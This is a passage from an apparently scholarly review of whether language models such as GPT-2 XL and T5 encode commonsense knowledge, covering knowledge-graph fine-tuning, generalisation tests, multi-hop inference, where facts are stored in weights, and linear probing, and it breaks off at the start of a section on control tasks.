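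The result is also some evidence against the view that COMET gets its facts mainly from the graph. Raters accepted 41.7% of a sample from the full TransOMCS. At that rate, the training set would contain about 2.3 million acceptable tuples, twice the size of ATOMIC 2020's entire training set. If only the number of true facts in the graph mattered, this should have been enough. But a model that learns facts from tuples would also learn the false ones, so the failure doesn't rule out this view.

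West and colleagues tested every model on the same events, so their experiments better show how accuracy and quantity compare. They trained GPT-2 XL on three versions of the graph that GPT-3 wrote, each filtered more strictly than the last.

| Training tuples | Share of the tuples that raters accepted | Acceptance rate of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
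| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

The strictest filter removed more than half of the acceptable tuples, and the model trained on the rest did best. This fits better with fine-tuning teaching the model what counts as an acceptable answer than with it mainly teaching facts, since losing so many facts should have hurt performance. It also fits with a few million tuples being more than enough to teach that standard. But the filter relied on human judgments, so the stricter versions also carried more information about what people accept.

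Another weakness of the TransOMCS test is that its heads come from the same faulty source as its training tuples. Hwang and colleagues kept very common heads such as "I" and "they" out of the test set, but some of the rest may still have no sensible tail. Testing the TransOMCS models on ConceptNet's heads would avoid this problem, since most of the relations are the same. If their acceptance rate rose well above GPT-2 XL's zero-shot rate of 50.3%, the bad test heads would largely explain the original result, and the models would have learned a useful interface even from a noisy graph. If it stayed at or below that rate, the models would have learned to produce bad tails even for sensible heads.

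## How far generalisation reaches beyond the training examples

A model tested on unseen heads has usually still been fine-tuned on the same relation, many of the possible tails and some very similar heads. Other tests remove more of this overlap, so fine-tuning could have contributed less to a correct answer and more of it must have come from pretraining.

| What is new | Example | What success would suggest |
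|---|---|---|
| The head | Training covers adopting a dog, and the test asks what could stop X adopting a cat | The model knows something about cats, from pretraining or from other tuples |
| The head, which is also unlike any in training | Training covers only pets, and the test asks what could stop X refinancing a mortgage | Pretraining supplied most of the content, because there is no similar tuple to adapt |
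| The tail | The answer is that the landlord forbids pets, which is not a tail in any training tuple | The model got the answer from pretraining or assembled it from familiar parts |
| The relation | Training covers what things are used for, and the test asks what could hinder an event | Pretraining supplied the content, and the model can state it without practice on that relation |
| A word | The test says that a prindag is lighter than a fluberg and asks which floats better | The model can apply a general rule, since it has no stored facts about prindags |

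Failure is harder to interpret in every row, as it was with zero-shot prompts.

### How close the test is to the training set

Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, studied systems that classify ConceptNet tuples as true or false. The systems learned from 100,000 real tuples and from fakes with one part swapped at random. They started from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and were not language models.

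The researchers compared each test tuple they examined with the five closest training tuples and judged how new the test tuple was. In the standard test set, about 87% were minor rewordings of something in the training set. For example, the test tuple (egg, IsA, food) closely matched the training tuple (egg, IsA, type of food). Among true tuples from Wikipedia, only 19% were rewordings. Even these figures may understate how much the test sets overlap with the training set. For instance, the researchers found nothing directly related to the tuple about humans having five fingers on each hand, although the training set had one about five toes on each foot.

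To measure novelty automatically, they defined a distance between two tuples *a* and *b*:

d(a, b) = ‖head(a) − head(b)‖ + ‖tail(a) − tail(b)‖

Here head(a) is the average of the vectors for the words in *a*'s head, and tail(a) is the same average for its tail. A test tuple's novelty is its distance from the nearest training tuple. The tuples (fish, AtLocation, water) and (fish, AtLocation, in water) are very close, because their heads are identical and their tails differ only by the word "in". This crude measure ignores the relation, and its correlation with the human judgments of novelty was only 0.22 to 0.47.

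Still, F1 scores fell steadily as the distance grew.

| System | Closest third of the test set | Middle third | Furthest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 95.0 | 92.0 | 72.0 |
| Factorized | 92.2 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| Prototypical | 91.1 | 83.9 | 57.4 |

The Factorized system adds up three scores, for how well the head suits the tail, the head suits the relation and the tail suits the relation. The Prototypical system leaves out the head-tail score, so it can learn that "food" is a common tail for IsA, but not that eggs in particular are food. It still scored 91.1 on the closest third, so a high score there requires very little knowledge of individual facts.

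Some of the drop in F1 may come from the fake tuples, because random swaps produce odd combinations. The furthest third therefore probably contained fewer true tuples, which tends to lower F1. But a similar drop appeared on candidate tuples from Wikipedia, none of which were deliberate fakes. People rated the neural network's top choices 2.47 out of 4 in the closest third and 1.41 in the furthest. Ratings for the Factorized system fell only from 2.58 to 2.26, so the furthest third contained better candidates than the ones the neural network chose.

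These trained systems lost their lead over BERT when Feldman and colleagues moved from ConceptNet to Wikipedia, as one would expect if much of that lead came from rewordings of training examples. However, the Wikipedia comparison is loose because different people probably rated BERT's choices. The trained systems' ratings are identical to those Jastrzębski and colleagues had published a year earlier.

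### New tails and new relations

Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, tested GPT-2 XL on the graphs ConceptNet, ATOMIC and TupleKB, the last of which contains scientific facts such as (salt, dissolve in, water). None of the test heads appeared in the training data. The table gives METEOR scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely a model's wording matches the tails in the graph.

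| Graph | Zero-shot | One similar tuple in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.178 |
| TupleKB | 0.026 | 0.087 | 0.215 |
| ATOMIC | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.291 |

Fine-tuning at least doubled the score on unseen heads for every graph, but it helped less with unseen tails. Wang and colleagues removed some or all of the training tuples whose tails also appeared in the test set. The more they removed, the worse the model did on test tuples with those tails. Its scores on tails that had never been in the training set were lower to begin with and hardly changed. The smaller training set can't explain the drop, because it should have lowered both sets of scores.

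The result is some evidence against the interface reading. If GPT-2 XL already encoded that people go to concerts to listen to music, it shouldn't matter much whether "listen to music" had been the tail for some other activity during fine-tuning. But METEOR compares wording, so a model that wasn't fine-tuned on that tail may answer "to hear a band" and score low, though the answer is just as true. Fine-tuning may also teach a model to choose from familiar tails and leave out an unfamiliar one even if it encodes the fact. Human ratings of the same answers would help to separate these explanations.

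To test generalisation to new relations, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on two of the graphs and then on the third, sometimes with only 1% of the third graph's training tuples. The model did no better on the third graph than one fine-tuned on that graph alone, and it needed just as many tuples. When they trained only small added layers, fine-tuning on the first two graphs made the results worse.

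This failure is not evidence against encoding, because both models had the same pretraining and so had access to any facts encoded there. It does count against one version of the interface reading, in which fine-tuning teaches a general skill of stating facts. With such a skill, practice at stating what things are used for should make it easier to learn to state why people do things. The result fits better with a separate interface for each relation, or at least for each graph. It also suggests that the models could not use facts from one graph in another, though the graphs had few facts in common, with only about 10% of ATOMIC's facts found in ConceptNet.

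A stricter test would be to query a model about a relation without training it on that relation. Success would be good evidence that the model encodes the knowledge, but failure would raise the same doubt as GPT-2 XL's failure on HinderedBy.

A model can fail to learn a new relation even when it can state the facts the relation depends on. In the experiment that assigned Paris a crab as its emblem, Mehri and Schütze call a fact "active" if it supports learning beyond its own recall, and "inert" if the model can recall it but can't build on it. They found that a linear probe's accuracy before fine-tuning predicted success on new subjects, even after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and how many subjects and answers there were. The correlations were between 0.70 and 0.82. The model still encodes an inert fact,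 so failure to generalise is weak evidence that a fact is missing.

### Words that no text contains

Psychologists have long used invented words to study how people reason about things they know nothing about, as *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) notes. Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *RICA*, did the same with language models. One of their items says that a prindag is lighter than a fluberg, and the model has to choose whether the prindag should float "more" or "less". No model can have stored a fact about prindags, so it has to apply a rule about weight and floating. (The rule is a rough one, since heavy logs float and light pebbles sink.)

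Without fine-tuning, BERT, RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and ERNIE (a model with extra knowledge added in training) all scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. People scored 91.7%.

The models' 50% score is weak evidence that they lacked the rules. They strongly preferred positive words such as "more" and "easier" regardless of the item, and these words are about five times as common in books as their opposites. On a balanced test, a model that always answers "more" will score 50% whether or not it encodes anything about floating. Scoring the words by pointwise mutual information might have revealed some knowledge that the bias hid.

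Fine-tuning made some of the models less biased, so the results after fine-tuning are more informative. The best models reached almost 90% accuracy on new program-generated items, but every model stayed near 50% on 1,600 items written by people. RoBERTa-large still scored near 50% on these after 80,000 training examples. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models had learned patterns in the generated sentences rather than the rules.

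That seems likely, but the human-written items also test whether a model can handle changes in wording. They vary the wording of each of 80 rules with negations, opposites and paraphrases, for example by changing "fit into" to "not contain". A model could encode the fact that small things fit into large ones but fail to apply it to a sentence worded that way. In items about social situations, replacing the odd words with ordinary names made little difference, so the odd words did not cause the difficulty, at least there.

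A model can still pass a test that uses invented words by simple association, because it may have seen the ordinary words around them, such as "lighter" and "float", together many times. *COMPS* (2022) raises this problem for its own items, such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." A model can't have memorised that wugs fly, but it can connect "robin" with "fly" and ignore the wug. Some models passed items of this kind after failing on the underlying fact about the real animal, so they can't have been reasoning from that fact.

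### Facts or patterns of words

A model may correctly complete "A robin can" with "fly" only because the words "robin" and "fly" often appeared near each other in its training data. In that case, it encodes the fact only in the loosest sense, without linking robins to birds and birds to flying.

A model's ability to combine what it has read matters most for facts that nobody writes down. Commonsense includes many such facts because of reporting bias. The model may work them out this way, but it would miss them if it learned only which words go together.

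*Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?* (Porada, Sordoni and Cheung, 2021) looked for this kind of inference during BERT's pre-training. Each of its 711 examples has a general statement ("A bird can fly"), a specific one that follows from it ("A robin can fly") and the link between them ("A robin is a bird").

1. They pretrained a BERT model for a million steps and saved copies at 20 points along the way.
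2. They put 20 general statements into a batch of ordinary training text and updated a copy's parameters once.
3. They measured how much the update changed the probability of the right word in each specific statement.
4. They compared this with the change for a control word, taken from a related category such as fish.

The change for a statement *h* after an update on a premise *x* is:

Δ(h) = log p(h | θˣ) − log p(h | θ)

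If BERT were inferring facts about robins from facts about birds, an update on a fact about birds should raise the probability of the right word about robins more than that of the control word, and the gap should grow as BERT learned to reason. Instead, by the end of pretraining, the update raised both probabilities equally. BERT's knowledge of robins had improved in the meantime, so Porada and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from words occurring together and not from inference.

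In the second half of pretraining, statements like "A bird can fly" raised the probability that a robin is a fish more than the probability that it is a bird. This result is less bad than it looks, because the fact that birds fly doesn't imply that robins are birds, and so gives even a perfect reasoner no reason to favour "bird".

A more serious weakness of the main result is that the facts were not new. The later copies of BERT had probably been trained on many statements that birds fly, so one more may have had little effect. The experiment is good evidence that BERT didn't apply a single sentence about birds to robins, but weaker evidence about what it could infer from a whole corpus.

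Fine-tuning the same copies of BERT gave a very different result. The task was to judge whether a specific statement was true, given only the general one. The input did not include the fact that a robin is a bird, for example. A copy from late in pretraining was right 89% of the time on entities absent from the fine-tuning examples, while copies from the start of pretraining were at chance. Pretraining had therefore supplied information connecting robins with birds, even though BERT showed no sign of using it to learn new facts.

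### Whether newer models infer what their text leaves out

Later experiments use invented facts instead of familiar ones. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the pretraining data of OLMo, a family of open models. Probability rose most for the passages' own sentences, less for paraphrases, and least for conclusions that combine several sentences. The rise for conclusions may not reflect inference, because a passage about Martian politics will make almost any related sentence more probable. The gain from each passage did not increase in later stages of pretraining, as with BERT, but it was larger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion.

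Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, found much clearer inference, and it did improve with pretraining. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a family tree, in which close relatives share more properties. They then mixed sentences about these properties into the continued pretraining of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. No sentence mentioned the tree. One property, which the nonsense phrase "chubbles bragely" describes, belonged to a single entity called a bisder. The question was whether a model would extend it to the ruper, the bisder's closest relative. Sobotka and colleagues measured this with an induction advantage, averaged over several sentence templates:

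advantage = log p(P | E) − mean of log p(C | E)

*E* is the ruper, *P* is the bisder's property, and each *C* is a property that appeared in training only with a more distant entity. The advantage was positive, meaning that the models favoured the bisder's property for the ruper over the properties of more distant entities. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties that defined the tree. Models pretrained on more ordinary text generally showed a larger advantage.

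This makes it harder to distinguish facts from patterns of words. The models could use only information about which words occurred together, but no sentence had ever paired the ruper with the bisder's property. They must have used a more general pattern, that rupers and bisders tend to have things in common. In the same way, a model could come to expect that an unfamiliar small bird can fly. Such expectations are not strict rules. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, found that models are more likely to extend a new property from one category to another when the two are both related and very similar.

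The result is limited because the synthetic facts were in every batch for 5,000 steps, repeated far more than most real facts are, and the models lost the pattern once training no longer included those sentences. A model that assigns a higher probability to an inferred fact also wouldn't necessarily state it. With the same amount of data, larger models showed a smaller advantage, perhaps because they could memorise each fact separately.

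*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models could sometimes infer information that was only implicit across many training examples and state it without writing out any reasoning, and that GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5.

Combining two specific facts is harder. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts about marriages and birthplaces, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models did no better than chance when asked directly where Russ's spouse was born, although they had learned both facts and usually got the answer when they could write out the steps. They did better when both facts appeared in the same training document.

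Models also did better when one of the facts came from pretraining. After learning an invented person's favourite programming language, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered about 20% of questions such as who created that language. Balesni and colleagues don't know why a pretrained fact helps so much. Models learn most everyday facts in pretraining, so experiments with two invented facts probably understate what they can do with everyday facts.

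Other controlled experiments confirm that a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models could combine facts only when the second step resembled the combinations they had trained on. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed a network that learned to answer some two-step questions, then got worse at them with further training even though it could still recall both facts.

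A model may answer a multi-step question about real facts correctly because the subject and the answer appeared together in its training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions where that might have happened. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* instead uses combinations that nobody is likely to have written down, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year given by 1900 plus an element's atomic number. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. For the two newer models, the question was followed by a meaningless count to 300, which gave them more computation before they answered. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%.

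Ordinary pretraining at a modest scale seems to produce little of this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored at best about 50% on very simple two-step questions where guessing would score 33%, even though the prompt contained all the facts they needed.

Porada and colleagues may have been right about BERT, but their conclusion no longer holds for language models in general. Newer models can infer things that their training text never states, so the absence of a commonsense fact from that text doesn't show that a model lacks it. However, the new evidence comes from invented and encyclopaedic facts, and none of it shows that a large model learned an everyday fact by inference. It also doesn't show whether a model works out the connection between the allergy and the cat once, during pretraining, or anew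 each time someone asks.

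## Learning from a few examples, and which weights change

To limit how much fine-tuning could teach, Da and colleagues cut the training set to three tuples for each of ATOMIC 2020's 23 relations. A model can learn from those 69 tuples what kind of answer each relation calls for, but they contain very little about the heads in the test set. They reasoned that a model that does well after such training must have learned most of the facts in pretraining, which is the interface reading.

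Their main model was T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters and was pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. They fine-tuned it on tuples worded as English prompts. The table gives acceptance rates on unseen heads.

| Model | Three tuples per relation | Full graph |
|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 75.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 40.1% | 72.5% |

With less than 0.01% of the tuples, T5-11B came within 11 points of its result with the full graph. *Understanding Few-Shot Commonsense Knowledge Models*, an earlier version of the paper, reports 78.6% with five tuples per relation and includes some of the model's answers. For example, it answered that someone who wants to learn to sing would want to take voice lessons, and that a lack of money might stop someone from taking a pet to the vet. Five random examples per relation are unlikely to have supplied either answer.

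A rough calculation supports the reasoning. Suppose T5 needs 30 bits to encode each tail before training. By the logic of excess description length, the measure Donoway and colleagues proposed, 69 tails can then supply at most about 2,000 bits, enough for some 20 unrelated facts at 100 bits each. T5 may still have learned a few general rules from the tuples, but it can't have learned thousands of separate facts from them.

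### The missing baselines

Raters never judged T5's zero-shot answers, so nobody knows how many of the 75.7 points came from the 69 examples. For the zero-shot answers, the paper gives only automatic scores. T5's BLEU-1 rises from 6.7 with no examples to 24.2 with three per relation and 48.2 with the full graph. The 6.7 is doubtful, because T5 learned to fill short gaps, and Da and colleagues had to make it fill as many as seven in a row to get a whole tail. A high zero-shot acceptance rate would be consistent with the claim that T5 encoded the facts, but it would mean that T5 could already express many of them and that fine-tuning brought out fewer than it seems.

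Da and colleagues also don't report results for a network trained on the same few examples without pretraining. Such a network would almost certainly fail because 69 phrases are too few to learn English from, so its failure would reveal little about commonsense. A better control would be to answer every test head with one of the three training tails for that relation. If raters accepted 30% of those answers, a good part of T5's score could come from stock phrases.

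*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a more general control. It trains only a random fraction *p* of a model's weights for *t* steps, and divides the resulting score by the score from training all of them:

R = e(M at step t, fraction p) / e(M at step t, all weights)

It then repeats the measurement on models of similar size that probably lack the behaviour. If a model already encodes what stops people from adopting cats, it should need fewer adjustable weights to start expressing that knowledge than a comparable model that doesn't encode it.

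### What the result says about smaller models

The same experiment with GPT-2 XL gives almost no support to the interface reading. The 69 tuples raised its acceptance rate by only 3.5 points over zero-shot, and the full graph added another 32 points. As with examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL may have lacked the facts or failed to work out what each relation meant.

T5-11B and GPT-2 XL differ in pretraining text and task as well as size. Comparing T5 models with 60 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters removes those two differences. Larger models did better throughout, and the gap was widest with few examples. That pattern also fits both explanations, because more examples could help a small model by supplying facts or by clarifying the question.

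Hwang and colleagues found zero-shot failures in GPT-2 XL, while the best evidence that a few examples are enough comes from T5-11B, a model seven times as large. T5-11B's success shows that pretraining can teach a model a great many commonsense facts, but not that GPT-2 XL had learned them.

### Natural, shuffled and new prompts

If fine-tuning teaches an interface, a prompt that makes the relation clear from the start should speed up learning. Da and colleagues compared English prompts with new symbols, one per relation, whose meaning T5-11B had to learn from the examples. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts, and shuffling them so that the words no longer properly described the relation. The table shows BLEU-1 scores.

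| Form of the relation | 3 examples per relation | 30 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 24.2 | 31.9 | 39.1 |
| New symbol | 13.9 | 18.1 | 25.2 |
| Shuffled prompt | not reported | 15.6 | not reported |
| Paraphrased prompt | not reported | 30.5 | not reported |

With new symbols, T5 needed 300 examples per relation to do about as well as it did with English prompts and three examples. The tuples were of the same kind in both cases, so the difference came from what T5 had learned in pretraining about phrases like "is used for". Shuffled prompts did slightly worse than symbols with no prior meaning, which suggests that wrong words misled the model. These results are strong evidence that T5 already understood the relations, but weaker evidence that it knew the individual facts, since a model could understand a question without knowing the answer.

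In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers also set aside six relations, fine-tuned T5 on all the tuples for the others, and then tested it on the six. T5 did far better than it did without that training, but the advantage disappeared once it had about 30 examples of the new relation. Wang and colleagues had found no such benefit between graphs, but Da and colleagues' relations all came from one graph and had English prompts. The gain may not have come from pretraining alone, because hundreds of thousands of tuples about what people want or need also contain hints about what might hinder them.

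### Measuring how far the weights moved

Da and colleagues then examined what the training had changed inside the model. T5 has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, each made of a stack of layers. The attention matrices in a layer determine which words the model draws information from and what it takes from them. The feed-forward matrices then transform the result separately at each position in the text.

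For a matrix with *N* weights, θ before training and θ′ afterwards, the normalised L1 distance is the average size of the change:

d = (1 / N) Σᵢ |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ|

The angular distance treats all the weights in the matrix as one long vector and measures how far it turned, as a fraction of a half-turn:

a = (1 / π) arccos [ θ · θ′ / (‖θ‖ ‖θ′‖) ]

If training doubles the weights of a two-weight matrix from 3 and 4 to 6 and 8, the L1 distance is (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5, but the angular distance is zero because the weight vector still points the same way. If training instead swaps the weights to 4 and 3, the L1 distance is only 1, but the vector turns by about 16 degrees, an angular distance of 0.09.

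The researchers also measured how concentrated the changes were, using the area under a curve of the individual changes. L1 distance can't show this, because it is the same whether four weights each move by 0.1 or one moves by 0.4 and the other three don't move.

Fine-tuning mostly changed the decoder's attention matrices and changed the feed-forward layers little. Da and colleagues took this as further support for the interface reading. On their account, the feed-forward layers hold the facts, and fine-tuning mainly adjusted how the decoder retrieves and states them. This inference holds only if models store facts in their feed-forward layers and a small change to those layers can't add many facts.

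### Do feed-forward layers store facts?

The idea comes largely from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They pointed out that a feed-forward layer has the form of a lookup table:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here *x* is the internal state at one position. Each row of *K* is a key, a pattern that the layer compares with *x* to get a score. The function *f* typically turns negative scores into zero. Each row of *V* is a value, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by the resulting scores. If *x* scores 2 on one key and −1 on another, the output contains twice the first value and none of the second.

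Geva and colleagues examined 160 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each key, experts looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text with the highest scores, and they found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers often responded to shallow patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to subjects, such as television shows. The researchers also checked whether the word a value favoured was the one that came next in its key's highest-scoring text. In the upper layers, the two words matched up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% by chance.

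These findings concern patterns in text and predictions of the next word, not facts as such. A single key also did not usually determine a prediction. Hundreds of keys were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value.

Later researchers tried to locate where models store particular facts. In causal tracing, they disrupt the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, until the model no longer outputs Seattle as the tower's location. They then restore the original internal states a few layers at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to change a fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, got right, they used an editing method called ROME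 to replace the answer with a false one by altering one feed-forward matrix.

The edits worked just as well in places where tracing had found no sign of the fact. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing results explained another 0.1%. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. If they are right, training could change a model somewhere other than where it stored the relevant facts.

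Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, went further and argued that feed-forward layers store only patterns for producing words, not knowledge. In one commonsense example, they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also found that methods for locating facts work equally well on grammar. In BERT, one unit responded to "this" and "that" and another to "these" and "those", but switching them off changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between right and wrong grammar.

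The toothache example is good evidence that the edit installed a narrow link between words, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 XL stored the original fact, which worked for both phrasings. The feed-forward layers may have held several copies of that fact, and the edit may have changed only one.

More recent work mostly points to feed-forward layers as the main store of facts, but not the only one. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built feed-forward layers to hold chosen facts, and could change which facts a small model stated by swapping one layer for another. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) ran similar experiments with books and their authors, and found that a swap raised the model's loss on other words by only about 3%. These experiments show that feed-forward layers can hold facts separately from the rest of a model, but not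 that ordinary pretraining separates them this cleanly.

In models trained in the usual way, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that removing feed-forward layers damaged factual recall the most, but that attention mattered too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that GPT and Llama models seem to store facts mainly in early feed-forward layers, while Qwen models store a substantial share in early attention layers. All of these models are decoder-only, so the results may not carry over to T5, which also has an encoder.

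### Training only some of the weights

Freezing part of a model and seeing what the rest can learn is a more direct check of Da and colleagues' inference. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using encyclopaedic facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably when prompted with examples and 8,000 it could not answer at all. They then tested it on these questions and on other facts it had known before training.

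| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training set | Known facts outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model how to answer the questions but almost none of the new facts. This is the best support for the idea that changes in attention act as an interface to knowledge the model already has. If T5 works the same way, the changes in its decoder's attention probably added few facts.

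*In-Cell Learning* (2026) uses a training method that keeps weight changes so small that the model's saved file stays the same. Under that limit, attention weights absorbed invented facts about as efficiently as feed-forward weights, at 117 and 118 bits per million trainable parameters. So attention can take in new facts under some kinds of training, even though it took in hardly any in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

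### Why a small change could still add a fact

The result from *In-Cell Learning* also counts against the assumption that small changes can't add facts, and simple arithmetic shows how they could. Suppose a unit in a feed-forward layer receives 10,000 inputs, each equal to 0.01 when the text concerns cats and allergies. Raising all 10,000 weights by 0.01 raises the unit's output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times the change to each weight. For text that produces an unrelated pattern of inputs, some positive and some negative, the effects of these changes largely cancel out.

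ROME uses the same effect. It adds to one matrix the product of two vectors, one that matches the subject and one that pushes the output towards the new answer. In GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found that editing a single matrix in one of 28 layers achieved 99% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability, even though the change would be very small when averaged over the whole model.

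Matrix size could also account for some of the contrast that Da and colleagues found. In a typical model, a feed-forward matrix has four times as many weights as an attention matrix, so the same total change gives it only a quarter of the normalised L1 distance.

The weights that change most during fine-tuning are not always the ones that matter. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models on encyclopaedic questions, then restored the most-changed weights to their original values. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without harming the answers, and restoring weights sometimes raised accuracy by more than 10%. Much of the change that Da and colleagues measured in the attention matrices may likewise have contributed nothing.

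The weight changes are therefore consistent with the interface reading but add little support for it. The small number of examples is stronger evidence, because it limits how much the model could have learned from the training, regardless of where the model stored it.

### Old facts are quicker to learn than new ones

Learning speed offers evidence that doesn't depend on where the model stores facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) began by estimating which encyclopaedic facts a Google model, PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and took 17 answers each time. They counted a fact as unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions, varying the share of unknown facts.

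When half the training facts were unknown, the model learned the known ones much faster. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked when it had learned most of the known training facts and only a few of the unknown ones. One would expect this if the model already encoded the known facts and only had to learn to state them in the required form.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one kind of fact at a time. The table shows accuracy on test questions that were not in the training set. A fact is "reliably known" if the original model's most probable answer was always correct, and "partly known" if that answer was correct with some sets of examples but not others.

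| Training facts | Reliably known test facts | Partly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 98.7% | 60.1% | 0.6% |
| Partly known | 98.4% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| Unknown, stopped early | 95.6% | 52.9% | 0.6% |
| Unknown, 50 passes | 55.8% | 36.6% | 3.2% |

Even when trained only on facts it did not know, the model could state 95.6% of the facts it knew best if training stopped early. The content of those examples was no help with other questions, so they must have taught the model how to answer. But the choice of examples made a 17-point difference on partly known facts, so fine-tuning taught more than a format.

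As the last column shows, fine-tuning on other facts brought out almost nothing that 170 prompted answers had missed. For encyclopaedic facts, then, light training and few-shot prompts seem to draw out much the same knowledge. Ye and colleagues found that very little training is enough. Their Llama models did best after 240 examples, and some were up to 14% worse after 1,920.

The decline with further training is a problem for anyone using fine-tuning to find out what a model encodes. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% within one or two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts in that set. The forgetting came from overlap between similar subjects. Teaching the model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece made it more likely to misplace real cities such as Milan. Using random identifiers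 instead of city names caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts.

This suggests another reason why training on the error-filled TransOMCS graph lowered acceptance rates. Its false tuples were new to the models and concerned ordinary things, so learning them could have interfered with the models' knowledge of true facts about the same things. Such interference may also keep a fully trained COMET from stating some facts that its base model encoded.

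These experiments are hard to repeat with commonsense. Gekhman and colleagues used real facts that their model hadn't learned, because an invented answer about a real subject may contradict something the model already encodes. Real commonsense facts that a large model hasn't learned are hard to find. A researcher could instead invent hindrances, for example that X can't adopt a cat because X owns a blue kettle. But if the model learned this more slowly than it learned that an allergy is a hindrance, the reason might be that owning a kettle makes no sense as an obstacle, rather than that the model had already encoded the allergy as one.

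## Reading facts from internal states

Prompting and fine-tuning both test a model through its output, while probing looks for facts in its internal states. If a probe can sort true statements from false ones using only these states, the model may encode facts that it doesn't express, or the probe may have learned to do the sorting itself.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's internal states distinguish real obstacles to adopting a cat from absurd ones.

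1. The researcher writes statements about obstacles and labels each one true or false.
2. The model processes each statement, and the researcher records the internal state at one layer, often at the last token. The model's parameters stay fixed.
3. A training program adjusts the probe until it predicts the labels from the recorded states.
4. The researcher tests the probe on statements that were not in its training data.

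The most common kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *h* is the internal state, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Real states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. In it, training gives *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. The test statement "A landlord can stop someone adopting a cat" produces the state (1.5, 0.5), so *w* · *h* + *b* is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. "A spoon can stop someone adopting a cat" produces (0, 1), which gives a total of −2 and a probability of about 0.12, so the probe classifies both statements correctly.

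The probe may have succeeded because the model computed something like "this is a real obstacle" and the probe detected it. But the state also encodes which words the statement used, so the probe may instead have learned from its training labels that landlords are obstacles and cutlery isn't.

### Control tasks

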